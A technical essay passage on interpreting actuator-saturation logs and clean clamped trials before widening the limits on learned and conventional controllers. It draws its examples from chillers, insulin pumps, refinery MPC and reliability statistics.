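The limiter's log shows an excess of 2°F, but the total excess is 4°F. If the operator raises the limiter's cap from 46°F to 48°F, the chiller still runs at 45°F. The next trial will then go as well as the last, and the operator may conclude that the plant tolerates 48°F even though it has never received that temperature.

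Every layer should therefore record the command it receives, the command it sends on and the limit that was active. If two limits produce the same command, as the rate and range clamps do on the first step of the chiller example, the log should name both. The final applied command should be read from the equipment, because a record of what the software sent won't show any clipping that happened afterwards.

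The log also needs to record which controller was in charge. When the rule-based fallback takes over in the Darmstadt heating network, the policy's proposals have no effect. The difference between those proposals and the fallback's commands then measures how much the two controllers disagree, not how hard the policy is hitting a clamp.

### Policies that can't exceed their own limits

A policy that ends in a tanh function, like an optimiser with built-in limits, never outputs a command outside its permitted range. If that range matches the clamp, the excess over the clamp is always zero, even when the policy spends the whole trial at the edge of its range. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that raw inputs of 3, 4 and 5 to the tanh produce nearly identical outputs, all above 99% of the limit.

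A tanh output never quite reaches its limit, so researchers count outputs close to it. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* uses a threshold of 90% of the limit, which corresponds to a raw input of about 1.5. Engineers can also log the raw input, which at least distinguishes a policy just past the threshold from one far beyond it.

However, the raw input is a poor predictor of what the policy would do with wider limits. Inputs of 3 and 5 move the plant almost identically, so training hardly favored one over the other. The software may also clip the raw input. The visual-control method does this before applying tanh, because random exploration has little effect on the output where tanh is flat.

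Training can also keep a policy away from its limits. In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, methods that penalise abrupt changes kept the raw inputs of two networks within ±0.6 and ±0.4 once they had settled. After tanh, these inputs give at most 54% and 38% of the permitted output. Saturation disappears here partly because the designers rewarded smoothness.

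Stretching such a policy's output to a wider range raises its gain in proportion, which is why the level in the previous section's tank began to swing when the limit went from 0.2 to 1. Dividing the raw input by five at the same time keeps the gain near the target unchanged. The tank's policy then becomes *u* = −tanh(*x*), and the level settles smoothly, but larger corrections still differ from those in the trial. At a deviation of 0.2, the command changes from −0.152 to −0.197, and at 0.5 from −0.197 to −0.462. It is usually better to give the policy its full range from the start and put a separate limiter after it, so that the log can also record how far its commands exceed the limit.

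### Controllers that work at their limits

Some good controllers spend much of their time in saturation. A bang-bang controller switches between its two extremes. Whether that is the best strategy depends partly on how the reward treats effort. Seyde and colleagues work this out for plants in which the command enters the equations linearly. Let *b* be the benefit of one more unit of command at a given moment, and let the command *a* lie between −1 and 1. The best choice of *a* maximises *ba* minus the cost of the command.

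| Cost of the command | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if *b* is positive, −1 if *b* is negative |
| Equal to its size, \|*a*\| | 1 or −1 if \|*b*\| is above 1, otherwise 0 |
| Equal to its square, *a*² | *b*/2, or the nearest limit if \|*b*\| is above 2 |

Before blaming the policy for a log full of saturation, an operator should find out what the reward was.

Seyde and colleagues tested how much ordinary trained policies rely on extreme commands. They took policies that had been free to choose any command and trained students to copy them using only the extremes. The students did well on every task tested except a simulated humanoid. Both kinds of policy handled noisy, delayed and missing sensor signals about equally well, perhaps because the robots' own dynamics smoothed out the abrupt commands. These tests were all in simulation, though, and constant switching on real equipment uses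 energy and wears out parts.

Penalising large or abrupt commands reduces the switching, but the penalised policies were only slightly more robust, and on some tasks with rare rewards they learned to avoid the penalty by doing almost nothing. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) therefore start training with a few coarse commands and add finer ones later, so that the policy explores broadly at first and can act more smoothly at the end.

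Policies that use only the two extreme commands are still competitive. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compares several methods on eight simulated tasks. The two-level policy was best on both walking tasks for a two-legged robot, scoring 738 on the faster one against 713 for SGQN, which can use up to nine levels. SGQN was best on four other tasks and scored 924 against 812 on a four-legged robot. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer commands, because the methods also learn in different ways.

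The saturation fraction alone can't distinguish good policies from bad ones, even when the best strategy is known. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, a simulated cart must stop at a target as quickly as possible, and the best strategy is always full thrust one way and then the other. The study compares ordinary training with two modified versions. One pushes the policy towards its limits at all times, and the other does so only when the output is already close to them.

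| Training | Steps at 90% of the limit or more | Starts from which the cart reached the target | Mean steps taken (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32% | 100% | 31.6 |
| Pushed at all times | 99% | 2% | 195.5 |
| Pushed only near the limits | 5% | 58% | 108.6 |

The best possible result was about 30.3 steps. The worst policy was saturated almost constantly, but the policy with the least saturation also failed on many starts. Counting saturated steps does not measure when the switch happens.

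There is also no normal level of saturation to compare against. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of outputs above 95% of the limit for simulated robots. With one training method, the share ranged from 0.7% for a humanoid in a simple maze to 60.7% for a four-legged robot in a hard one. A different method gave 92.3% on the humanoid's task. On one pushing task, three training runs of the same method averaged 13.9%, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points. Retraining a policy between stages can evidently change its saturation greatly, so earlier figures may no longer apply.

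A more useful comparison is with the same policy running behind the same clamps in a simulator. If the simulator predicts 30% saturation in hot weather, 30% in the plant is unremarkable, but 70% means that either the simulator is wrong or something in the plant has changed.

### Rare contact in hard conditions

A low saturation figure can also be misleading, because the controller may hit its clamps only when control is hardest. Suppose the outdoor temperature at a chiller plant is above 95°F for 2% of the year, about 175 hours, and the controller is saturated for half of those hours and at no other time. Its saturation figure is 50% for the hot hours but only 1% for the whole year, which would suggest that it hardly needs more room.

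Operators can calculate every measure separately for each operating regime, such as hot weather, startup or part load. If the trial never included a regime, its entry should be "no data" rather than zero, because a winter trial with no clamp contact provides no information about saturation in August.

Automated insulin pumps, whose controllers are mostly not learned, read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose within fixed limits. According to *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*, these systems can have trouble controlling glucose during illness, before menstruation, after high-fat meals and during hormonal surges in puberty, often because of the limits on automatic delivery. Users then have to give themselves extra insulin by hand and may take too much. An average over ordinary days would hide most of these episodes.

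### A pump that limits time at the limit

One of these pumps, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, acts on how long its controller stays at a clamp. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the controller as a PID algorithm rather than a learned one, although the pump sets some starting values from several days of the user's data. In Auto Mode, the controller adjusts basal insulin, the background supply, between a minimum and a maximum.

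According to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, the pump requires a blood glucose reading from the user after 4 hours at maximum delivery or 2.5 hours at minimum delivery. If it doesn't get one, it switches to a constant rate based on past delivery, which doesn't depend on current sensor readings. If nobody resolves the problem within 90 minutes, the pump leaves Auto Mode.

This rule would respond to a 4.8-hour block at the maximum but ignore 12 minutes there in every hour, although both add up to 20% of the day. (NASA's F-15 tests, covered later, also used a persistence counter.) The blood test is a sensible response because a long stay at a limit may mean the sensor is wrong, and a second measurement can check that. In a chiller plant, a technician could check the sensor with a separate thermometer.

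Published trials give only indirect evidence of how often these timers fire, because they count exits from Auto Mode. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children for three months and recorded 5.8 exits per child per week. Most exits came after prolonged high glucose, failed sensor checks or missed calibrations, and the trial gives no separate figure for the timers. Exit counts also leave out every time a family did the blood test in time. The pump's high-glucose alarms, however, go off after one hour above 300 mg/dL or three hours above 250 mg/dL, so in severe cases they could come before the four-hour timer.

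The exit rate also changes as users gain experience. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* followed children and adolescents moving from injections to the pump, and their exit rate fell from 8.4 per week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month. Data from the first two weeks alone would have overestimated the later rate by a factor of two.

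Some users stopped using the 670G because of its frequent exits from Auto Mode and its calibration requests, and Medtronic designed the next algorithm to reduce both. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) tested it on 157 adolescents and adults in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* and recorded 1.2 exits per person per week. The most common causes were users switching Auto Mode off (0.3), missed calibrations (0.3) and expired sensors (0.2), so the delivery timers can have caused at most about 0.4 exits per week. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports 0.9 exits per week among 4,120 people in ordinary use, of which the system triggered 0.4.

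According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the 780G, the commercial pump with the newer algorithm, can also give a separate correction dose when basal delivery reaches its maximum. It can do so only if glucose is above 6.7 mmol/L (about 120 mg/dL) and the calculated dose is more than 10% of the maximum insulin limit.

In the trial by Carlson and colleagues, automatic corrections made up 22% of all insulin given as separate doses, and 66% at night. Time with low glucose fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, and nobody had a severe episode while the corrections were on. The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra doses. A log of basal delivery alone would show the controller stuck at its maximum, even while it was giving more insulin through automatic corrections.

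## What the direction of pressure means

The sign of the excess shows which limit the controller was pressing against, which a saturation figure of 20% doesn't show by itself. The direction affects what an operator should check before loosening a limit. In the chiller example, an excess of +3°F means the policy is proposing warmer water, and therefore less cooling. On a fan, a positive excess would mean more cooling, so operators need to interpret the sign separately for each actuator.

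Two numbers are enough to separate the main patterns. Let *N*₊ and *N*₋ be the numbers of saturated steps with positive and negative excess, and let *R* be the number of saturated runs, with a new run starting whenever the side changes. Then

$$D=\frac{N_+-N_-}{N_++N_-},\qquad W=\frac{\text{changes of side between runs}}{R-1}$$

A controller that only presses against its upper limit has *D* = 1 and *W* = 0. The unstable tank policy, which hit opposite limits on alternate steps, has *D* = 0 and *W* = 1. A chiller controller that hits its upper limit on 100 summer afternoons and its lower limit for equally long on 100 winter nights also has *D* = 0, but its *W* is only 1/199. Counting steps is better here than adding up the excess, because the unstable policy's negative excesses were four times as large as its positive ones, so a sum would make its pressure look mostly one-sided.

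A healthy controller that follows the daily load may also show two-sided pressure on its rate clamps, upward every morning and downward every evening.

### Steady pressure on one side

A sound policy can fail a clamped trial if a disturbance is too large for the clamp. Take the tank with the 0.3 leak again, now with a gentler policy:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)+0.3+u(t),\qquad u(t)=-0.5\,x(t)$$

The alarm band is ±1 and the deviation starts at zero. With *u* clamped to ±0.2, the deviation reaches 0.45 at step 2, where the policy proposes −0.225 and saturates. From then on, all the pressure is on the lower clamp, and the deviation climbs by 0.1 per step, passing 1 at step 8. With a clamp of ±1, the same policy never saturates, and the deviation settles at 0.6, where the policy removes exactly what the leak adds.

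An engineer could work most of this out from the failed trial. The change in level not caused by the command, *x*(*t*+1) − *x*(*t*) − *u*(*t*), is 0.3 at every step, which is more than the clamp, so no policy could have held the level. The proposals grow by 0.05 for every 0.1 rise in the deviation, which gives a gain of 0.5, well below the tank's critical gain of 2. With a gain of 3, the level would have drifted past the alarm in much the same way, but the proposals would have grown six times as fast.

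A faulty sensor can produce exactly the same log. Suppose there is no leak, but the sensor's reading drifts upwards by 0.3 per step. The policy responds to the reading and drains a tank that was at the right level.

| Clamp on *u* | Reading at step 8 | True deviation with the leak | True deviation with the drifting sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | −1.35 |
| ±1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.80 |

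Widening the clamp fixes the first problem but worsens the second. In the second case, it also stops the alarm, because the reading now settles inside the band while the tank keeps emptying. This log can't be used to tell the two cases apart, but measuring the tank's level with a dipstick could.

The leak and the drifting sensor are two of five common explanations for steady pressure:

| Possible cause | Extra measurement |
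|---|---|
| A real disturbance that needs more than the clamp allows | The disturbance itself, such as inflow or heat load |
| An economic gain beyond the limit | Cost at the limit and slightly inside it, in similar conditions |
| A biased or drifting sensor | A second, independent sensor |
| A wrong model or reward | Predicted against actual response, and outcomes that the reward leaves out |
| An over-aggressive policy | How steeply the proposals rise with the measurements, compared with the plant's critical gain |

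The operator of the chiller could check for an economic gain by lowering the cap from 46°F to 45°F on some days and comparing energy use. If energy use rises on those days, warmer water probably saves energy, at least near the limit. But the reward could still be wrong. A policy rewarded for saving energy and not penalised for humidity would also press steadily for warmer water, and the comparison would show the same saving, so someone has to measure the humidity as well.

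Adaptive controllers can also press against limits on their internal numbers. One weight of the neural network on NASA's F-15 did so in two tests, which a later section covers.

Engineers working on conventional building control have long treated steady pressure as a symptom with many possible causes. ASHRAE (2024), a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, gives fault rules for air handlers, the units that heat or cool a building's air. One rule covers the case where the cooling valve is commanded almost fully open and the air is still too warm. It lists seven possible causes, which are sensor error, a stuck valve, a fouled or undersized coil, a lack of sufficiently cold water, and three faults in other cooling or heating equipment. Poor tuning is not among them. When a fan at full speed can't maintain the pressure in the ducts, one possible cause is another loop's setpoint.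 If that setpoint makes the supply air too warm, the rooms need more air than the fan can deliver.

An actuator can also be at its limit while the plant is exactly on target. Schein (2006), in *Results from Field Testing of Embedded Air Handling Unit*, has a separate rule for a fully open cooling valve with no temperature error. The rule is a warning that the temperature will drift if the load increases, and it lists the same nine possible causes as when the error is already present. An operator who reviews only the tank's level or the building's temperature would miss this stage, in which the controller is holding the target but cannot move the actuator any further.

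### Alternation between sides

When the controller keeps switching from one limit to the other, the first cause to suspect is an over-aggressive policy. LoopKit's documentation for Loop, an open-source insulin system that is rule-based rather than learned, describes glucose repeatedly rising and falling while the insulin rate cycles between zero and a high value. The usual cause is a sensitivity setting that is too low. This setting is the fall in glucose that the software expects from one unit of insulin. If glucose is 100 mg/dL too high, a setting of 50 mg/dL per unit calls for 2 units. Raising the setting to 55, the size of change LoopKit suggests trying, reduces the dose to about 1.8 units and lowers the controller's gain by 9%. LoopKit adds that sensitivity may not be the only cause, and that the cause is harder to identify when food is involved.

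ASHRAE has a similar rule for an air handler that switches between heating and the various forms of cooling more than seven times in an hour. It lists two possible causes, a poorly tuned loop and a mechanical problem. For example, a sticking valve can make a well-tuned controller oscillate.

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses commands by optimising the plant's predicted behaviour within limits. Its targets can also jump from one limit to another. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues attribute these jumps to a mismatch between model and plant, a numerically fragile model, faulty instruments or tightened limits. Prices can contribute too. If two feeds share a pump and earn almost the same per tonne, a small price change can make the optimiser switch entirely from one to the other.

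Holding the command constant for a while can help narrow down the cause of an oscillation, provided the plant can tolerate it. If the oscillation stops, the loop was probably causing it. If it continues, the cause is more likely outside the loop, perhaps a machine upstream that switches on and off, and the policy may be opposing it reasonably well. A second sensor can show whether the plant is oscillating at all. A technician can distinguish an aggressive policy from a sticking valve by comparing the valve's commanded and actual positions.

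When switching between extremes is the best strategy, as it was for the simulated cart, the switching should bring the plant to its target and then become less frequent or stop.

### Pressure only in certain conditions

Pressure that appears only on hot afternoons has the same possible causes, but several tend to occur together. The heat load is high, electricity may be at its peak price, the sun may be shining on the outdoor sensor, and the policy's training may have included few such hours.

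Engineers can separate some of these explanations using existing records. If the policy presses against its limit on hot Sundays when electricity is cheap, but not on cool weekdays when it is expensive, heat is the more likely explanation. The reverse would suggest an economic cause. Engineers can check the sensor against a shaded thermometer. A lack of training data is harder to detect, but they can count how many training hours had similar conditions. If there were very few, the policy's proposals in those conditions deserve less trust, whatever their direction.

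ASHRAE's rules define five operating states, such as heating or cooling with outdoor air, and apply different fault tests in each. They suspend the tests for 30 minutes after certain changes of mode, and a fault must then last another 30 minutes before the operator is alerted. These defaults are deliberately set to miss some real faults rather than raise false alarms, because operators stop responding to an alarm that is often wrong. For a learned controller about to gain more authority, it may be better to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer faults, since a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

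### When one limit changes the pressure on another

When a controller has several actuators, the limit it presses against may be far from the cause of the pressure. Suppose two feeds, A and B, share a compressor. Each extra tonne of A earns 1 and each extra tonne of B earns 3. B can rise by at most 2 tonnes, and the two together by at most 3. The best plan is to add 2 of B and 1 of A. If an operator tightens the shared limit from 3 to 1, the best plan is still to add 2 of B, because B is worth more, but also to cut A by 1. The command for A has changed direction although A is as profitable as before. Someone looking only at A might conclude that the controller had found a reason to produce less of it.

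Elnawawi and colleagues describe this kind of reversal at a much larger scale. At the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, a cracking unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Its conventional MPC controller has 108 variables and uses a fixed model, not a learned one. In one case, the feed-rate target, normally at its upper limit, suddenly dropped. The researchers discarded every variable whose limit status had not changed around that time, which left about 30. From these, they found that the controller had been increasing the steam to a downstream column for several hours to keep the column's temperature and ethane content within limits. The pressure drop across the column then surged, and the controller cut the feed. Plant engineers thought the most likely cause was lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane.

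In the second case, over about 14 hours, the temperature at the reactor's outlet repeatedly fell from its upper limit whenever the pressure difference between the reactor and the catalyst regenerator was at its own limit. The controller had to maintain a safe pressure drop across a catalyst valve, because otherwise oil vapour could flow backwards and cause an explosion. Adjusting the pressure difference was the preferred way to do this, so when that reached its limit, the controller lowered the temperature instead.

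In both cases, pressure on a limit disappeared because the controller had reached a limit elsewhere. A learned policy with several actuators could behave the same way, so it makes sense to examine all the limits on one timeline before changing any of them. Elnawawi and colleagues also warn that operators tighten limits during an upset or an instrument fault and sometimes forget to restore them, which leaves the controller with fewer ways to respond.

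### What a limit costs

MPC has a particularly useful way of telling which limits matter. Let *J*\* be the lowest predicted cost that the optimiser can achieve when a command may not exceed *c*. The price of the limit is

$$\lambda=-\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial c}$$

The limit's Lagrange multiplier, which most optimisers calculate anyway, estimates how much the objective would improve if *c* rose slightly. A limit that doesn't affect the solution has a multiplier of zero. In the compressor example, where the aim is to maximise earnings, the shared limit's multiplier is 1 because one more unit of capacity lets the plant run one more tonne of A.

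A limit's shadow price is the rate at which the cost falls when the limit is relaxed slightly, so it can overstate the gain from a larger change. Suppose the cost of a chilled-water setpoint *s* is (*s* − 49)², so that the best setpoint is 49°F, and the cap is 46°F. The shadow price is then 6 per degree. Raising the cap by one degree saves 5, the next degree saves 3 and the third saves 1. The total is 9, half of the 18 that the initial price would suggest for three degrees. When each extra degree saves no more than the one before, as here, the price multiplied by the number of degrees gives an upper bound on the saving. That bound is still only the model's estimate, and it covers only the costs that the engineers included.

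Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, applied these prices to a distillation column in a refinery's cracking unit to find limits that operators had tightened during a disturbance and not restored. The column's conventional MPC controller handles 47 variables. The researchers built a copy of its optimisation problem, simplified to steady operation, and ran it on 48 hourly snapshots of plant data.

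In the snapshot described in detail, 8 of the 58 limits were active. One was set aside because the plant had already violated it. Four of the other seven matched the values in the controller's documentation, so the advice was to leave them alone. These four included the three limits with the highest prices, about 24 million, 21 million and 810,000 in the controller's cost units. A high price is therefore a reason to review a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong, because engineers may have set it for reasons that the cost function leaves out.

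The remaining three were tighter than the documentation specified. For these, Vargan and colleagues also solved the problem again with the documented limit and divided the improvement by the size of the change:

| Limit (all upper limits) | Operators' value | Documented value | Price from the multiplier | Price from solving again | Total predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 20 | 368 | 369 | 9,999 | 9,999 | about 10,000 |
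| Variable 8 | 316 | 326 | 9,999 | 9,999 | about 100,000 |
| Variable 1 | 191.5 | 195 | 100 | 93.2 | about 330 |

The last column is the re-solved price times the size of the change. It shows a weakness of ranking limits by price. Variables 20 and 8 have the same price, but restoring variable 8's limit is worth ten times as much because that limit has further to move. The identical prices may also be partly an artefact, because the model lets the optimiser exceed many limits for a penalty. Once it does, the price can simply reflect the penalty the engineers chose.

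The two methods ranked the limits identically at all 48 snapshots. This is good evidence that multipliers are accurate enough for small corrections, since the changes here were all under 2%, except for variable 8, which moved by about 3%. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate enough for staged widening, where a step may double a clamp. The second method suits large steps better because it calculates the effect of the whole change. It needs one more optimisation for each limit, but this plant had only about three limits to check at a time. Both methods rely on the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that the plant would achieve the predicted gain.

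### Allowing for variability

A plant varies randomly around the optimiser's target, so if the target is right at a quality limit, a good share of the product will fall outside it. Agarwal (2007), in *Probabilistic Approach for MPC Performance Assessment*, reviews an earlier method that allows for this by keeping the average two standard deviations inside each limit. With a standard deviation of 1°F and an upper limit of 50°F, the average has to stay at or below 48°F. Raising the limit by 1°F would let the average rise to 49°F, but so would halving the standard deviation. Better control within the existing limit may therefore give the same benefit as a wider one.

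When Agarwal tried that earlier method on two distillation columns, some of its recommendations were impractical, such as relaxing a limit by 100% or more, or changing product quality limits that the operators wanted to keep.

Agarwal, Huang and Tamayo (2007), in *Bayesian Approach for Constraint Analysis of MPC and Industrial Application*, therefore considered only relaxations of 10%, and only for limits that operators were willing to change. Each column had seven of these. Relaxing or keeping each one gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and for each combination the method does the following:

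1. It finds the best average operating point.
2. It adds the plant's usual variation around that point, assuming a normal distribution.
3. It calculates the probability that each important quality variable falls below its limits, above them or in each of four equal zones between them.
4. It weights the return in each zone by its probability, with possible penalties outside the limits.

A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, connects the decisions to the results. Engineers can use it forwards, to estimate the return from relaxing a given limit, or backwards, to find the changes most likely to produce a target return.

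On an industrial column with 13 variables, relaxing the limit on reflux (condensed product that returns to the top of the column) raised the expected return from 123.20 to 123.80 units (about 0.5%). For a target of 123.90, the network selected three limits to relax, including that one. On a simulated column, relaxing a single limit raised the expected return from 145.36 to 173.27 (19%). Agarwal and colleagues calculated all these figures rather than changing the limits and measuring the result. A count of saturated steps could not have shown that relaxing an active limit on the industrial column would add so much less than relaxing a limit on the simulated one.

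The method also assumes that the variation stays the same when the limits change, which is plausible for a 10% relaxation under a conventional controller but a poor assumption for a learned policy whose oscillations grow as its clamp widens.

### A learned controller's own estimate

Reinforcement learning often trains a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward from issuing a given command in a given state. An engineer can measure how fast this estimate rises as the command approaches the clamp. If it is still rising at the clamp, widening the clamp would appear to allow more reward.

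This is a much weaker guide than a multiplier from a well-tested model, mainly because the critic has no data beyond the clamp. Suppose each degree of warmer chilled water saves 2 units of cost a day, but each degree above 47°F also adds 5 units for removing humidity. In a trial capped at 46°F, a straight line fits the data perfectly, and a critic that has learned this line predicts that going to 49°F would save 6 units. The change would actually save 6 units and add 10, a net loss of 4. Another critic could fit the same data equally well and predict a loss, since a network's predictions outside its data depend on its structure and on chance in training.

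An MPC model may leave out humidity too, and then its multiplier will be wrong in the same way. But engineers can usually read the model's assumptions, such as how much a one-degree change in setpoint changes power use, and check each against physics or a step test. A network is hard to check this way. The policy also makes the problem worse by choosing commands with high critic values, which favours commands whose value the critic has overestimated.

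The training log can introduce another error. If it pairs outcomes with proposed commands, the critic learns that proposals of 47, 48 and 49°F all lead to the same result, because the chiller received 46°F each time. Its estimate is then flat above 46°F, so raising the limit appears to have no benefit. If the log pairs outcomes with applied commands, the critic learns nothing about higher setpoints and has to extrapolate. Applied commands are the better choice, but neither log contains outcomes from running the chiller above 46°F.

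The estimate also assumes that the clamp will stay in place at every later step, because the critic was trained during a clamped trial. It therefore doesn't predict what would happen if the operator relaxed the clamp permanently.

Some engineers train several critics and compare them. Disagreement beyond the clamp is a useful warning, but agreement offers little reassurance because critics trained on the same narrow data can make the same mistake. The critic's slope may help engineers decide which limit to investigate first, but it should not count as evidence that the limit is safe to move.

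### Insulin systems that can cut before they can add

Operators can also widen authority in one direction at a time, as they do with OpenAPS and AndroidAPS, two open-source insulin systems that are rule-based like Loop. Too much insulin can quickly become dangerous, so in the early stages the software can reduce insulin but add very little.

AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* describes the stages. At first, the software only makes suggestions, and the user decides whether to carry them out. The next stage, Low Glucose Suspend, caps insulin on board, the insulin still active from earlier doses, at zero. The software counts insulin on board relative to the user's normal background supply, so it can be negative after a cut. The software can reduce the background supply if glucose falls, but if glucose rises, it may add insulin back only when an earlier cut has left insulin on board below zero.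 In the following stage, according to AndroidAPS's *Objectives (Ziele)*, users raise the cap above zero and gradually lower their glucose targets.

A clean record from the cut-only stage is evidence that the software cuts insulin at sensible times, but it provides very little evidence about how well the software adds insulin, because the software has hardly added any. The tank shows how such a stage could mislead. Suppose the tank has no leak, and the unstable policy *u* = −3*x* can lower the level by up to 0.2 per step but never raise it. From a deviation of 0.01, the policy proposes −0.03 and the level goes to −0.02. It then proposes +0.06, the limiter sends zero, and the level stays at −0.02 forever. The log shows a steady plant and mild pressure on one side, which seems to justify allowing some upward movement. Once the operator allows it, the level starts to swing between −0.08 and 0.12.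 The one-sided limit had hidden the policy's instability by preventing these swings.

Users of these systems also have to interpret pressure on the cap once the cap is above zero. OpenAPS's *Going beyond low glucose suspend mode* recommends observing the cut-only stage for several days, then setting a cap of about three times the user's highest hourly background rate. If the software consistently needs rates high enough to reach this cap, OpenAPS attributes the pressure to wrong background settings, a missed meal dose, illness or some other unusual circumstance, and tells the user to intervene by hand. It doesn't treat the pressure as a reason to raise the cap.

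The size of a cap also can't be interpreted without knowing what the cap covers. In AndroidAPS's older algorithm, the cap applies only to insulin from background adjustments, and the highest setting allowed for an adult is 7 units. In the newer one, the cap also includes meal doses, and the maximum is 22. If a user kept a cap of 7 when switching to the newer algorithm, one large meal dose could use up all of it, and the software would be held at a limit that had never been a problem before.

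AndroidAPS can also reduce its own authority. If it detects duplicate glucose readings, which suggest a data fault, it switches back to Low Glucose Suspend. In that mode it can still cut insulin, but it can no longer push glucose below normal by adding insulin in response to a false high reading.

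## What a clean clamped trial proves

A clamped trial tests a policy and a limiter together. If 300 shifts pass without a failure, the operators have good evidence that this combination works on this plant in these conditions. (A failure is any event they agreed beforehand to count, such as an alarm or an emergency stop.) Once they widen the clamps, they are running a different combination with no record of its own. How much of the old record they can use depends mostly on how many shifts had any clamp contact.

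### The contact-rate bound

Suppose the operators could rerun a logged shift with wider clamps but the same starting state, weather, load and other disturbances. A shift without clamp contact would run identically. In a shift with contact, the two runs would match until the first contact and might diverge after it, and the log doesn't show how the rerun would have ended.

Let *q* be the share of all shifts that failed without any clamp contact, and *C* the share that had contact. The contact-free failures would also have happened with wider clamps, and the contact-free successes would still have been successes. Of the shifts with contact, anything from none to all could have failed. The failure rate with wider clamps, *W*, therefore satisfies

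$$q\;\le\;W\;\le\;q+C$$

(A failure that comes before the first contact in its shift belongs in *q* too, and that shift then drops out of *C*.)

The log alone can't narrow this range, and the tank from earlier sections gives an example at each end. The unstable policy *u* = −3*x* hits its ±0.2 clamp in every shift and never sets off the alarm. The bound on *W* is 0 to 100%, and the true figure is 100% because every shift would fail with a clamp of ±3. When the tank has a leak, the gentler policy *u* = −0.5*x* also hits its ±0.2 clamp in every shift, and those shifts fail. The bound is again 0 to 100%, but the true figure is 0 because a clamp of ±1 would prevent the failures.

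### Three hundred clean shifts

If shifts are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean shifts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit on *p*:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 shifts, the limit is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out rates above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

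The rule covers only failures that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says reviewers should check any report of zero events for how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. A chiller trial with no humidity sensor can't count humidity failures, and 100 days may be too short for corrosion to appear.

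For a clean trial, the 1% limit applies to the clamped system. The limit for wider clamps depends on the contact count:

| Shifts with contact, out of 300 | 95% limit, clamped system | Range for wider clamps at the observed rates | 95% upper limit for wider clamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 6 | 1% | 0 to 2% | about 4% |
| 60 | 1% | 0 to 20% | 24% |
| 240 | 1% | 0 to 80% | 84% |

The last column allows for sampling error. It counts shifts that had contact together with shifts that failed without it. *W* can't exceed the true share of these shifts, so an ordinary upper confidence limit on that share also applies to *W*.

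If the controller often reaches the clamps, a longer trial hardly helps predict how it would behave with wider ones. After 30,000 clean shifts with clamp contact in 80% of them, the upper limit on the clamped system's failure rate would be 0.01% of shifts, but the failure rate with wider clamps could still be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

These figures also assume that the shifts are independent. The 300 eight-hour shifts fill 100 days. If the weather or a batch of raw material makes all three shifts in a day succeed or fail together, the trial has only 100 independent results, and the limit for the clamped system rises to 3%. If all the shifts in a week succeed or fail together, there are only 14 independent results, and the limit is 19%.

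*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out what an assessor can claim without assuming independence. As tests accumulate without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the system meets a target failure rate at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run is also what a system would produce if its results tended to repeat, whatever its underlying failure rate.

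### What has to stay the same

The bound compares each shift with a hypothetical copy in which only the clamps differ. The later period with wider clamps may also have different weather, more relaxed operators or a retrained policy.

**Disturbances.** Suppose that contact occurred in 2 of 280 mild shifts and 4 of 20 hot ones, for an overall rate of 2%. If 60% of the shifts next summer are hot and the rate for each kind of weather stays the same, the overall contact rate will be 12%, so the ceiling on *W* will be six times as high. That figure is uncertain, since 4 contacts in 20 hot shifts are compatible with a true rate of up to 40%. The rule of three also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. Twenty clean hot shifts would only put an upper limit of 14% on the clamped system's failure rate in hot weather,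 and the actual rate could be lower.

Old evidence is still useful after conditions change, but it can be worth much less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and must now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario per thousand is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 90%, roughly the same effect as adding 120 clean summer scenarios.

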